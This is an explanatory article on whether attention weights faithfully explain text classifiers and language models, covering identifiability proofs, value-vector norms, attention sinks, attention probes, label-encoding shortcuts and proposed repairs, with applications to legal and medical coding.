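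In general, T weights must reproduce d output entries and add up to 1, which leaves at least T − d − 1 of them free to vary. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so weights become free to vary at 66 tokens. A 179-token review leaves at least 114 free weights in every row of every head. However, the proof does not guarantee that the alternative weights look different, because there may be little room to move the weight if nearly all of it is on one token.

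Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention as a remedy. It removes the part of the weights that the value vectors cancel out. The last column of the table shows the result, which is the same for both sets of weights. Its entries add up to 0.96 rather than 1, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that is also unique but remains a probability distribution.

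Effective attention is unique, but that does not make it a measure of importance. In the example, "was" now scores as high as "dull". Effective attention is the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among all those that would produce the same output, and there is no reason these should best describe what mattered.

Effective attention is more useful for finding attention weight that has no effect. On Wikipedia passages, BERT's raw weights peak in the middle layers on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Effective attention does not have this peak, nor the sharp peak on punctuation that the raw weights show in layers 10 to 12.

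In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that alternative weights count only if a head can compute them from its queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected similarly about recurrent networks. Queries and keys also have a limited number of entries, which rules out some of the alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are unique more often than the earlier proof suggests, but still not reliably. They also built transformers with longer value vectors, which make the weights unique for longer texts, and found no loss of performance across ten text classification data sets.

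Even unique weights can carry a label code, as in the earlier example with the meaningless tokens A and B.

### Weight and vector length

A head adds up weighted vectors, so a token with a large weight contributes little if its vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output for token i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is token j's value vector after the head's output transformation. They propose measuring the length of α_ij f(x_j) instead of α_ij alone. For example, a separator with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 scores 0.3, while "dull" with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 scores 0.5.

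In BERT, on 992 Wikipedia passages, the separator, the classification token, commas and full stops had very large attention weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short. For the separator, the weight and the vector's length before weighting had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

This supports an earlier suggestion by Clark and colleagues (2019) that BERT's heads attend to the separator when the text contains nothing relevant to them. A head's weights must still add up to 1, and putting the weight on a token with a short vector lets the head add almost nothing.

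BERT plays down common words like "the" in a related way, mainly by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's rarity had almost no correlation with its weight (0.06). This is a kind of selection, but a heat map of the weights would not show most of it.

Length still leaves out direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include it by multiplying three factors:

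contribution = α_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j)

Here v_j is the transformed value vector, o_i is the output, and the bars denote length. A token whose vector points against the output gets a negative contribution.

To test the measure, they deleted the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens in four language models and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. They also deleted the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm. Raw attention weights gave the worst rankings, adding length improved them, and adding direction improved them most. The tests left out the first token and others like it, which draw weight without content, so these tokens cannot be the only reason the raw weights did badly.

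This is good evidence about which vectors matter inside a language model, but weaker evidence about classification, because the formula measures contribution to a layer's output. A token can contribute a lot to that output without affecting the label.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of weight but contributes little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) stresses that this mismatch between weight and content is essential, so high weight alone does not make a token a sink. In large language models, the sink is usually the first token, often a start marker that is identical in every text. In BERT-like models, *JTCSE* (2025) reports that the deeper layers focus on the separator or the final punctuation mark instead of the classification token.

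Attention sinks do not depend on what the text means. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), they persist even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token and the norm of its hidden state both jump at around layer 2. Leaving the first token off the heat map doesn't fully solve the problem, because further sinks appear deeper in the network and last for 2 to 22 layers, according to *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025).

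A sink can still be necessary. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks prevent the tokens' vectors from mixing too much. In its experiments, a model always trained with a start marker formed a sink on it, with a score of 91%. When the marker was removed, the score fell to 0.05% and the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker formed a sink on whatever token came first, and its loss hardly depended on whether a marker was present.

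Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose a more specific explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of tokens after the first point slightly towards one another, with an average cosine of about 0.2, so many small weights on irrelevant words would add up to a drift in one direction. The first token is the sink, and its value vectors are short and point slightly away from the others, with an average cosine of about −0.2, which partly cancels the drift. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the sink's value vectors towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also finds that sinks oppose the content tokens. The weight on a sink can therefore affect the computation even though the first token is no evidence for any label.

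The amount of weight on a sink can also carry information. If a head gives the start marker 90% of its weight in one text and 50% in another, the difference must come from the rest of the text, because the marker is the same in both. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) used such differences to detect false or unsupported statements. Its detector achieved state-of-the-art results using only scores calculated from the attention weights. It relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, whose weights have more effect on the model's output.

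This nearly tests whether a classifier's weights contain its label, although the weights here come from a model generating text. It shows that the pattern of weights is informative, but not that later layers use it. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a way they could. In its theoretical model, every token after a separator puts nearly all its weight on the separator and so receives the same "tag", which marks these tokens as a group. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks encode global information that affects a model's output. If these accounts are right, attention to a meaningless token can be part of the encoding.

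### Looking for a head that marks important words

Picking one of the 144 heads may not give an attention map that highlights sensible words. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) study how plausible attention is, meaning how well it matches the words people highlight to justify a label. They report that preliminary experiments on BERT-like models showed "little hope in finding a single layer or head to provide plausible explanations". They therefore used recurrent networks for their main experiments, in which they trained attention to be more plausible. Deeper contextualisation made the attention maps less plausible in these networks too, which fits the mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured.

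The report on BERT-like models is a single sentence without figures, and it concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness. Pruthi and colleagues found that student networks learned more from a BERT teacher's attention than from LIME, which suggests that the attention weights contain some useful information about which words matter.

Large weights do not identify the important heads, so choosing a faithful head would require interventions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task. Voita and colleagues found the same year that heads that put high weights on neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words had lower weights but were essential for unusual inputs. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled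 the weights of whole layers, which cannot identify such heads.

Some heads have recognisable roles. Bibal and colleagues cite findings that particular BERT heads track grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its direct object. They consider this a global explanation, which describes how the model works in general but not why it gave one review a negative label.

### One learned query over a language model

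Many recent classifiers return to a single attention layer. They are small classifiers, called probes, trained on the hidden states from one or more layers of a frozen large language model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the attention version, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had used earlier. This probe scores each token by the dot product of its hidden state with one trained vector, the query, and otherwise works like the attention layer of the recurrent classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a larger version with several queries and a small network that first transforms the hidden states.

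When the language model is frozen, training cannot move evidence between tokens' hidden states to suit the attention layer. But as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, each hidden state already contains information from the preceding tokens. Most of these models read left to right, so in "the film was dull" the state for "film" cannot contain anything about "dull", while the state for a full stop at the end can contain the whole verdict. A label code is still possible because the probe can raise or lower the full stop's score according to the verdict, which changes the weights of all the other tokens.

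*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares three ways of combining the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B. The simplest takes the mean or the maximum. The second uses learned softmax weights, first over the tokens in each layer and then over the layers. The third uses multi-head self-attention. The figures are accuracy, except those for ToxicChat, a collection of prompts to chatbots, which are F1 scores.

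| Data set | Mean or maximum | Learned weights | Multi-head self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Emotion | 69.2 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
| ToxicChat | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |

Learned weights added only one point on IMDB, much as they did in recurrent networks, but they helped far more on the task of distinguishing several emotions. A heat map of these token weights would need careful interpretation because a tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1. No token can therefore have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, and in a 179-token review the largest possible weight is about 4%, however decisive the word is.

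The weights over layers varied with the label. The probe spread its weight over layers 17 to 28 for toxic prompts that it classified correctly, and put most of it on layers 27 and 28 for harmless ones. When it made a mistake, the weights resembled the pattern for the class it predicted. One could therefore often guess the prediction from these weights alone, as we would expect on the encoding reading. Meyoyan and Del Corro suggest instead that each class is easiest to recognise at different depths, which would be a form of selection. The pattern fits both accounts, and it concerns layers rather than words.

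The clearest example of word selection comes from EleutherAI's *attention probes*, which tested probes on two small Gemma models. On a collection of short biographies, a probe with one query put its weight on gender-related words. The observation comes from selected examples and does not show how much the prediction depended on those words. Compared with mean pooling, probes with one query had mixed results and probes with eight queries mostly did better. The weights generally spread more evenly as the number of queries rose, so the version with the sharpest heat map was not the most accurate.

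Better accuracy does not show that the weights select important words, though researchers sometimes infer this. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a language model would answer it wrongly. On the question-answering data set SQuAD, a learned query raised the AUC by 8 to 18 points over mean pooling (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). They consider the gains consistent with the query selecting the most informative parts of the prompt, but weights that encoded the risk of an error could also raise the score. The choice of layer may also have contributed, because their mean-pooling baseline used only the last layer and they found intermediate layers more informative. The advantage disappeared on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

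A flat heat map is also ambiguous, since nearly equal weights may mean that the evidence is spread across the text or that the probe saw too few examples to learn where it was. *ReLope* (2026) starts its query near zero, which gives all tokens almost equal weights, and the probe must learn during training which ones to emphasise. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found attention pooling consistently worse than mean pooling when one label was much rarer than the other. It attributes this to training, which does little to make the query find evidence that seldom occurs, and reports that balancing the classes helped substantially.

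## Training attention to select words instead of encoding the label

Bai and colleagues attribute the combinatorial shortcut to training that pairs each text only with its own mask. To fix this, they propose random attention pretraining, which breaks the link between masks and texts, and mask-neutral learning, which breaks only the link between masks and labels. Other researchers have tried to improve attention maps by giving each word a fixed score, forcing most weights to zero, or training the weights to match words that people marked. These methods address other faults and don't stop the weights from encoding the label.

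### Random attention pretraining

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a random mask for each text and train the downstream part to predict the label from the masked text.
2. Freeze the downstream part.
3. Replace the random masks with an attention layer and train only that layer.

In step 1, an opening "the" is visible as often in positive texts as in negative ones, so it cannot come to signal the label. When the attention layer later trains on "the film was superb", highlighting "the" gives a loss of 0.69 and highlighting "superb" gives 0.11, so training moves weight to "superb".

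Bai and colleagues consider this method complete in theory, but random masks rarely show the useful words. A mask that shows 10 words of a 179-word review includes a given word 5.6% of the time, and both "not" and "good" only 0.3% of the time. The downstream part therefore trains mostly on uninformative fragments, but it must later give good estimates for carefully chosen words.

The method also protects only against attention weights that encode the label. A recurrent classifier's hidden states would still mix information from different words, so the classifier would need another fix, such as tying each hidden state to its word.

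### Reweighting the training examples

Mask-neutral learning keeps joint training but multiplies the loss on each example by

w = P(y) / P(y | m)

Here P(y) is how common the label is, and P(y | m) is its probability given the mask alone. An example counts less if its mask makes the label easy to guess, and more if its mask suggests the wrong label.

Suppose half of all texts are positive, but 90 of the 100 texts with a particular mask are positive. Each positive text with that mask gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each negative text with it gets 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The 90 positive texts then count as 50, and the 10 negative texts also count as 50, so the mask alone no longer helps predict the label.

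To derive the formula, Bai and colleagues imagine a neutral distribution Q of texts, labels and masks, from which ordinary training draws a biased sample. Let S = 1 if a combination reaches the downstream part. The observed distribution is then

P(x, y, m) = Q(x, y, m | S = 1)

They make three further assumptions:

- Under Q, the mask does not predict the label, so Q(y | m) = Q(y).
- Once the label and mask are known, the text has no further influence on whether the combination appears, and every combination has some chance of appearing. In symbols, Q(S = 1 | x, y, m) = Q(S = 1 | y, m) > 0.
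- Each mask and each label is as common under P as under Q.

Bayes' rule gives

P(y | m) = Q(S = 1 | y, m) Q(y | m) / Q(S = 1 | m)

By the first and third assumptions, Q(y | m) equals P(y) and Q(S = 1 | m) equals Q(S = 1). Dividing P(y) by P(y | m) therefore leaves

w = Q(S = 1) / Q(S = 1 | y, m)

By the second assumption, the denominator equals Q(S = 1 | x, y, m), which is P(x, y, m) Q(S = 1) / Q(x, y, m) by Bayes' rule. Substituting this gives

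w = Q(x, y, m) / P(x, y, m)

Multiplying by w thus turns an average over P into an average over Q. For any downstream function f and loss L,

E_P[w L(f(x⊙m), y)] = E_Q[L(f(x⊙m), y)]

The left side is something training can compute from the examples it has, and the right side is the loss under the neutral distribution.

The benefit depends on how neutral Q is. Reweighting changes how much each example counts, but it never gives the downstream part a text under a different mask. Ideally, the mask would be independent of both the text and the label. Bai and colleagues consider that intractable and require independence only from the label.

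A selector can still encode the label despite the reweighting. Suppose half the texts in each class open with "I" and the rest with "The". The selector shows the first word of positive texts that open with "I" and of negative texts that open with "The", and the second word of all other texts. It then shows the first word in half of each class, so P(y | m) is 0.5, every example has a weight of 1, and reweighting has no effect. But a visible opening "I" always means that the text is positive. Random pretraining would prevent this, because the downstream part would learn that "I" opens as many negative texts as positive ones.

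The method also needs a good estimate of P(y | m). Bai and colleagues train another classifier to predict the label from the mask, alternating between it and the rest of the network. The masks change during training, so this classifier has to be updated with them. Its errors matter most when the mask nearly determines the label. If P(y = 1 | m) is 0.999, a negative text with that mask gets a weight of 500. Even in the example with 90 positive texts, the ten negative texts supply half the total weight, which makes the 100 texts about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones.

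### The meaningless tokens after each repair

Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with the default tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". The table shows the combined share of attention on these four tokens, which would be 44.4% if attention were uniform.

| Downstream part | Training | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | ordinary | 68.3% | 93.5% |
| Pooling | random pretraining | 6.9% | 20.6% |
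| Pooling | reweighting | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Position-aware | ordinary | 17.0% | 85.2% |
| Position-aware | random pretraining | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| Position-aware | reweighting | 20.5% | 20.8% |

With pooling, reweighting nearly removed attention to the default tokens. With the position-aware network, these tokens' share of attention on positive reviews rose from 17.0% to 20.5%, but the difference between the classes almost disappeared. The difference matters more than the total because a token with the same weight in both classes cannot signal the label. No individual token's share differed by more than 2.2 percentage points between classes.

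Random pretraining is better justified in theory, but it left a larger difference. With pooling, "C" received 2.3% of the attention on positive reviews and 20.2% on negative ones. The word vector for "C" leans slightly towards "bad", so the frozen downstream part probably treats it as weak negative evidence. The attention layer can use that small error when the opening words of a negative review are uninformative.

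These figures do not rule out attention encoding the label in the review's own first five words, for instance by highlighting "I" in positive reviews and "this" in negative ones. Training a classifier on the attention weights alone would be a more complete test. Bai and colleagues also do not report classification accuracy for this experiment, so any loss of accuracy from the repairs is unknown.

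### Accuracy from the selected words

They mainly tested the repairs on the L2X selector that also received the output it was supposed to explain. The score is again how often the original classifier gives the same label when it receives only the selected features. The image tasks were to distinguish the digit 3 from 8 using 25 pixels (MNIST) and pullovers from shirts using 64 pixels (Fashion-MNIST).

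| Method | IMDB | Yelp | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 89.2% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| L2X with the output | 48.8% | 77.8% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| With the output and random pretraining | 97.1% | 99.0% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| With the output and reweighting | 94.3% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| LIME | 89.8% | 87.4% | 80.4% | 75.6% |
| AIL | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

On IMDB, both repairs improved the selector from no better than guessing to better than plain L2X. The original classifier was never trained with the selector, so the higher scores mean that the selected words had become much better evidence for that classifier.

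Random pretraining failed on MNIST, where accuracy fell to 66.3%, compared with 94.9% without any repair. Bai and colleagues suggest that people can often guess a review's sentiment from a few random words but can rarely identify a picture from a few random pixels. If so, the downstream part had too little to learn from in step 1. Reweighting did well on both image tasks, but on Yelp it only recovered what the selector had lost by receiving the output and did not beat plain L2X. Neither repair was best on all four data sets. Pretraining worked better with a powerful downstream part, and reweighting was more stable with a simple one.

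Bai and colleagues do not report results for the repairs without the extra output. The rise from 48.8% to 97.1% shows how much pretraining helps a selector that has this output. The rise from 89.2% to 97.1% reflects two changes, and the extra output may account for much of it.

AIL, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, did as well or better on most of the data sets. It also receives the output and the classifier's gradients. It trains the selector so that the selected features are predictive and the remaining ones are not. Bai and colleagues object that this can favour repetition. If a review contains "superb" twice and "well paced" once, selecting both copies of "superb" may best remove what is predictive from the remaining text, although "superb" and "well paced" would give a reader more information.

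### Explaining an output or reproducing it

A selector with access to the output can, like REAL-X, select only the words in a mixed review that agree with the verdict. The classifier will probably give the same verdict on those words, so the explanation will pass the test even if the review's praise and criticism were almost evenly balanced.

One of Bai and colleagues' examples shows the problem. A reviewer of a low-budget Shakespeare film wrote "It not a bad film but it not that good either" and ended by calling it a "vacant effort". The review's true label was negative, but the classifier called it positive. Plain L2X selected the words about a vacant effort, which the classifier labelled negative. With the output and either repair, the classifier labelled the selected words positive, as it had the full review. These selections are more consistent with the classifier, as Bai and colleagues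 say, but they leave out evidence that may have counted towards a negative label.

This follows from their definition of an ideal explanation, which requires the most favourable evidence, so the ideal explanation of a mixed review is one-sided. Knowing the output helps to find that evidence and does not violate the definition.

The choice of words can also reveal information about hidden words. A downstream part frozen after random pretraining cannot learn to use this information, but if the selector shows "superb" only in positive reviews, its choice still encodes the label in Puli and colleagues' sense. Of the methods described earlier, SUWR prevents this and REAL-X does not.

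High agreement therefore shows that the selected words are enough to reproduce the label, not that the classifier relied on them. Giving the selector the wrong output would be a useful check. If the selector could find ten words that made the classifier give the wrong label almost as often, a score of 97.1% would do little to explain why the classifier chose the right one. Liu and colleagues' attacker did something similar when it searched for misleading fragments. Another check is to remove the selected words and see whether the classifier's label changes.

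### Giving each word a fixed score

Task-specific scaling addresses the mixing of words in hidden states. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiply each weighted hidden state by a score that depends only on the word:

h_α = Σ_i α_i s(x_i) h_i

In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, and the word's score s(x_i) is that number times the sum of the entries in its embedding. "Dull" therefore has the same score in every text. Of the other two versions, one learns a separate number for each entry of the embedding, and the other passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional network.

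Chrysostomou and Aletras ran tests on five data sets, with five kinds of encoder and two forms of attention. Like Serrano and Smith, they ranked the words in each text by attention weight, by gradient or by the product of the two. They then deleted the words in order of importance and recorded when the predicted label changed. The table gives averages for the form of attention described earlier, with and without the simplest scaling.

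| Ranking | Label changed after one deletion, unscaled | Label changed after one deletion, scaled | Words deleted before a change, unscaled | Words deleted before a change, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 44% | 39% |
| Gradient | 8.2% | 10.2% | 36% | 21% |
| Product | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32% | 17% |

Scaling had little effect on classification performance. The improvement in word ranking was largest for long texts. On hospital records averaging 2,180 words, changing the label took about 44 deletions with the product ranking, down from 220.

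The plain attention weights improved much less, and the word with the highest attention weight became a slightly worse guide. This is because a word's contribution to the total is now α_i s(x_i) (θ · h_i), while a heat map of the weights shows only α_i. The gradient supplies the other two factors, so the improvement is mostly in explanations that multiply weight by gradient, rather than in the usual heat map.

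Part of the improvement may also come from the network rather than the ranking. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that other explanation methods usually needed fewer deletions in scaled networks too, which suggests that these networks' labels are easier to change. Their comparison with other methods has the same weakness because it also changes the network. On IMDB with BERT, changing a scaled network's label required deleting 7% of the words using the product ranking, while changing an unscaled network's label required deleting 23% when words were ranked by leaving each one out.

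The weights can still carry the label after scaling, and scaling can even make this easier. In an unscaled network, the weights on two tokens with the same value cannot carry the label. But suppose tokens A and B both have a value of 0.1, and training gives them scores of 1 and −1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.09 − 0.01, or +0.08. With the weights reversed, it is −0.08, so the weights can again carry the label. The deletion test would count A as an important word because deleting it could change the label.

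### Setting most weights to zero

A heat map with only a few dark words looks like a clear selection. Sparsemax produces such maps by choosing the non-negative weights that add up to 1 and are closest to the scores. For the earlier scores of 0, 1, 0 and 2, softmax gives "dull" a weight of 0.61, while sparsemax gives it 1 and the other three words exactly 0. If "film" had a score of 1.5 instead of 1, sparsemax would give it 0.25 and "dull" 0.75.

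Meister and colleagues tested whether this made attention agree better with gradient importance. In an LSTM on IMDB, Kendall's τ between attention and the importance of the hidden states rose from 0.77 to 0.98. The rise partly follows from the math, because a hidden state with zero weight usually doesn't affect the output, so its gradient is also zero. Agreement between attention and the importance of the words fell from 0.36 to 0.31.

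The results for words varied. On SST, agreement with gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.45 with the LSTM, but in a small transformer it fell on all three data sets, including from 0.67 to 0.44 on IMDB. Meister and colleagues also write that word importance becomes more spread out as attention becomes sparser. But under their definition of the sparsity setting, the negative correlation they report would mean the opposite, so this finding is hard to interpret. They acknowledge a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention helped a simple model guess a classifier's predictions. That test measures how useful the highlighted words are to another model, and this usefulness can increase even if agreement with gradients does not.

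Sparsemax makes the attention map easier to read, but sparse weights can still encode the label, perhaps more clearly than softmax weights. In the original example with A and B, putting all the weight on A in positive texts and on B in negative ones gives totals of +0.1 and −0.1, compared with +0.08 and −0.08 when the weight is split 0.9 to 0.1.

Making attention sparse throughout a transformer goes further, because it also limits how words mix. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds an on–off gate to every connection between tokens in a trained language model. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping prediction loss near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 originally. The much larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target of 2.29 compared with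 2.25.

Explaining a behaviour also required up to four times fewer attention heads and about a hundred times fewer connections. With so few connections, it should be easier to trace which words could have influenced a particular vector. But Draye and colleagues studied the internal workings of language models, not word maps for classifiers. The gates also depend on the tokens' vectors, which contain context after the first layer, so the pattern of open gates could still carry a label. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's limitation.

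### Training attention on words that people marked

Another approach is to train attention to highlight the words that people consider important. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 20,000 social media posts labelled normal, offensive or hate speech. People had marked the words that justified the last two labels. The training adds a loss for the difference between these marks and the classification token's weights in one of BERT's 144 attention heads. The table shows the effect of strengthening this loss. The overlap score counts a post as a match if the words the model highlights and the words people marked overlap by more than half.

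| Strength of the extra loss | Overlap score | Word-level F1 | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.671 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.694 |

The maps became far more plausible, and classification did not get worse. But the extra loss directly affects only one head, and the other 143 can still classify the text. Eilertsen and colleagues found similar results whichever head they trained in layers 6 to 11. This makes the method easy to use, but the same results would also be expected if the chosen head learned to highlight the marked words while the prediction depended mainly on the rest of the network.

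The tests of faithfulness do not show a clear improvement. Deleting the highlighted words lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.417 on average, compared with 0.447 for the words highlighted by an ordinary BERT's attention. On a Portuguese data set, the drop was 0.454, compared with 0.909 for the words that LIME selected for a similar model without this training.

A second test, called sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words and subtracts the resulting probability from the original one. The trained attention scored better, at −0.013 compared with 0.057 (lower is better). Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that sufficiency mainly reflects how the surrounding words affect the prediction. A low score can mean the removed words were distracting, so it doesn't establish that the classifier relied on the highlighted ones. They also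 trained four transformers to attend to human-marked words on six data sets. This sometimes improved classification, notably when BERT had to recognise arguments on new topics, but the results varied by task and model.

Training attention on human marks can itself teach it to signal the label. In a mixed review, an annotator would mark "superb" to justify a positive verdict and "dull" to justify a negative one. To reproduce these marks, the attention layer must predict the verdict, which its choice of words then reveals. Eilertsen and colleagues also applied the extra loss only to offensive and hateful posts, so the head could weight words differently in normal ones. In one post that the model correctly labelled non-offensive, the head put 99% of its weight on a reclaimed slur. Annotators mark similar words in hateful posts, but the slur can hardly have been the reason for a non-offensive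 label.

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this method with one that first trains BERT to predict which words people marked and then trains it to classify. On the English posts, training the head directly gave more plausible maps, with a word-level F1 of 0.651 compared with 0.504. But deleting the highlighted words lowered the probability of the prediction less, by 0.417 compared with 0.479. Across about ten versions of the two methods, one measure of plausibility correlated at −0.28 with a related measure of faithfulness. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to treat a plausible map as faithful.

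In a recurrent classifier with a single attention layer, the trained weights affect the prediction because every hidden state reaches the output through them. Of the three methods Nguyen and colleagues used to train such weights, training on words marked by people made the attention maps more plausible on all three data sets but worsened classification of sentence pairs. A weak penalty for spreading weight across many words also helped, but a stronger one left only "with" and "rug" highlighted in a pair of sentences about children on a rug, and lowered the F-score from 0.815 to about 0.793.

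Their third method trained attention to follow a rule that favoured nouns, verbs and adjectives, and gave more weight to words that annotators had marked often. On restaurant reviews, the resulting attention maps were even more plausible than those from training on the marks directly. The maps' agreement with the human marks levelled off when it matched the rule's own agreement with them. The rule contains no information about how the classifier reaches its decisions.

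## What an attention map can be used for

An attention map can support several claims, and each needs its own evidence. In the heat map of "the film was dull", for example, "dull" has a weight of 0.61.

### Four claims about a highlighted word

An attention map by itself supports only claims about the weights, such as "The attention layer gave 'dull' 61% of its weight." For BERT-base, such a claim must also specify which of the 144 heads the weight comes from.

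To show that the word "dull" in the input changed the prediction, someone has to delete or replace it, run the whole classifier again, and compare the effect with that of changing other words. Words with low attention weights need the same test, because the classifier can rely on them too.

"The classifier called the review negative because it treated 'dull' as criticism" is a claim about how the network works. If attention picks out important words, then a word that is dark on the map and changes the output when deleted probably had its effect through its content. That inference is weaker if attention is another layer of encoding, because deleting a word can also change the output by shifting weight between other tokens. Testing this claim therefore requires changing the attention weights and the hidden states separately, and checking whether the weights themselves encode the label.

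Saying that "dull" is a good reason to call the review negative is a claim about what people find reasonable. The evidence for it is people's ratings or the words they mark themselves, and neither requires running the classifier.

### Attended sentences in law and medicine

Some recent medical work moves from the first claim to the third without a test in between. *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* describes a patient for whom a model predicted an 86% risk of dying within 29 months. It attributes the score mainly to the patient's other illnesses and medication, because the sentences that mention them had attention weights of 0.081 and 0.069. If the weights add up to 1 across the sentences, whether 0.081 is high depends on the number of sentences in the report. Uniform attention over 12 sentences would give each one a weight of 0.083.

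*Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers* takes a fairly even attention map of a synthetic Norwegian clinical text as a sign that the model uses the whole context, but an even map is as ambiguous here as it is for probes.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* tests the sentences its classifier attends to. The classifier encodes each sentence of a legal case as a separate vector and has three attention heads for each statute. The explanation for a predicted statute is the top sentence from each head, at most three in total. For the European Convention's ban on discrimination, one such sentence reports an allegation that officers repeatedly referred to the applicant's Roma origin.

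The design avoids two problems of recurrent classifiers. Each sentence's vector contains nothing from other sentences, so a large weight applies to that sentence alone. Each sentence's score depends only on that sentence and the statute, so the layer cannot use the usual combinatorial shortcut.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* reports two measures. The necessity factor is the share of predictions that disappear when one removes the explanation sentences. The sufficiency factor is the share that remain when the classifier receives only those sentences.

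| Data set | Average sentences per test case | Predictions tested | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian criminal cases | 57 | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European human rights cases | 72 | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

The Indian result is fairly good evidence that the high-attention sentences affect the output, since removing at most three of about 57 changed 43% of predictions. But there is no comparison with removing randomly chosen sentences, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from choosing by attention. This comparison is even more important for the sufficiency figures, because a classifier that tends to predict a common article might do so from almost any three sentences. The paper suggests that necessity is low for the European cases because their long descriptions are repetitive.

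Some case descriptions also named the statutes that the classifier was supposed to predict, for example by saying that police had registered an offence under a particular section. The researchers therefore masked every number. Without this step, the map could have highlighted the section number, which would not have helped a lawyer with a new case even if the map was entirely faithful.

The same paper also uses language models to explain statutes in words, but its own authors rated these explanations from 0 to 2. When GPT-4o mini was prompted to list common features first and correctly judged a statute relevant, its explanations averaged 1.85 and 1.88 on the two data sets. These ratings measure whether people find the explanations acceptable, so they are not comparable with the removal results for attention.

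*CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) applies attention to medical coding, the task of assigning standard disease and procedure codes to hospital records. It computes attention weights for several descriptions of each code and calls the resulting average of hidden states an "evidence representation". An extra training loss moves this vector towards the vector for the correct code. The network could match the two vectors without giving high weight to the words that a human coder would cite.

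*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tests faithfulness and plausibility separately for three coding models with attention. It tests faithfulness by keeping or removing the most heavily weighted tokens and recording how much precision falls. This measures whether the model's codes are correct less often, not whether they change. If a highlighted phrase caused a wrong code, removing it could raise precision, and the test would count against the highlight even though it correctly identified the cause.

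To assess plausibility, they compare the highlights with passages that medical professionals marked in 150 records. These annotators marked about 36 passages per record, compared with 14 in an earlier collection. The difference matters because a record may mention diabetes several times, and if annotators mark only one mention, a map that highlights another counts as wrong.

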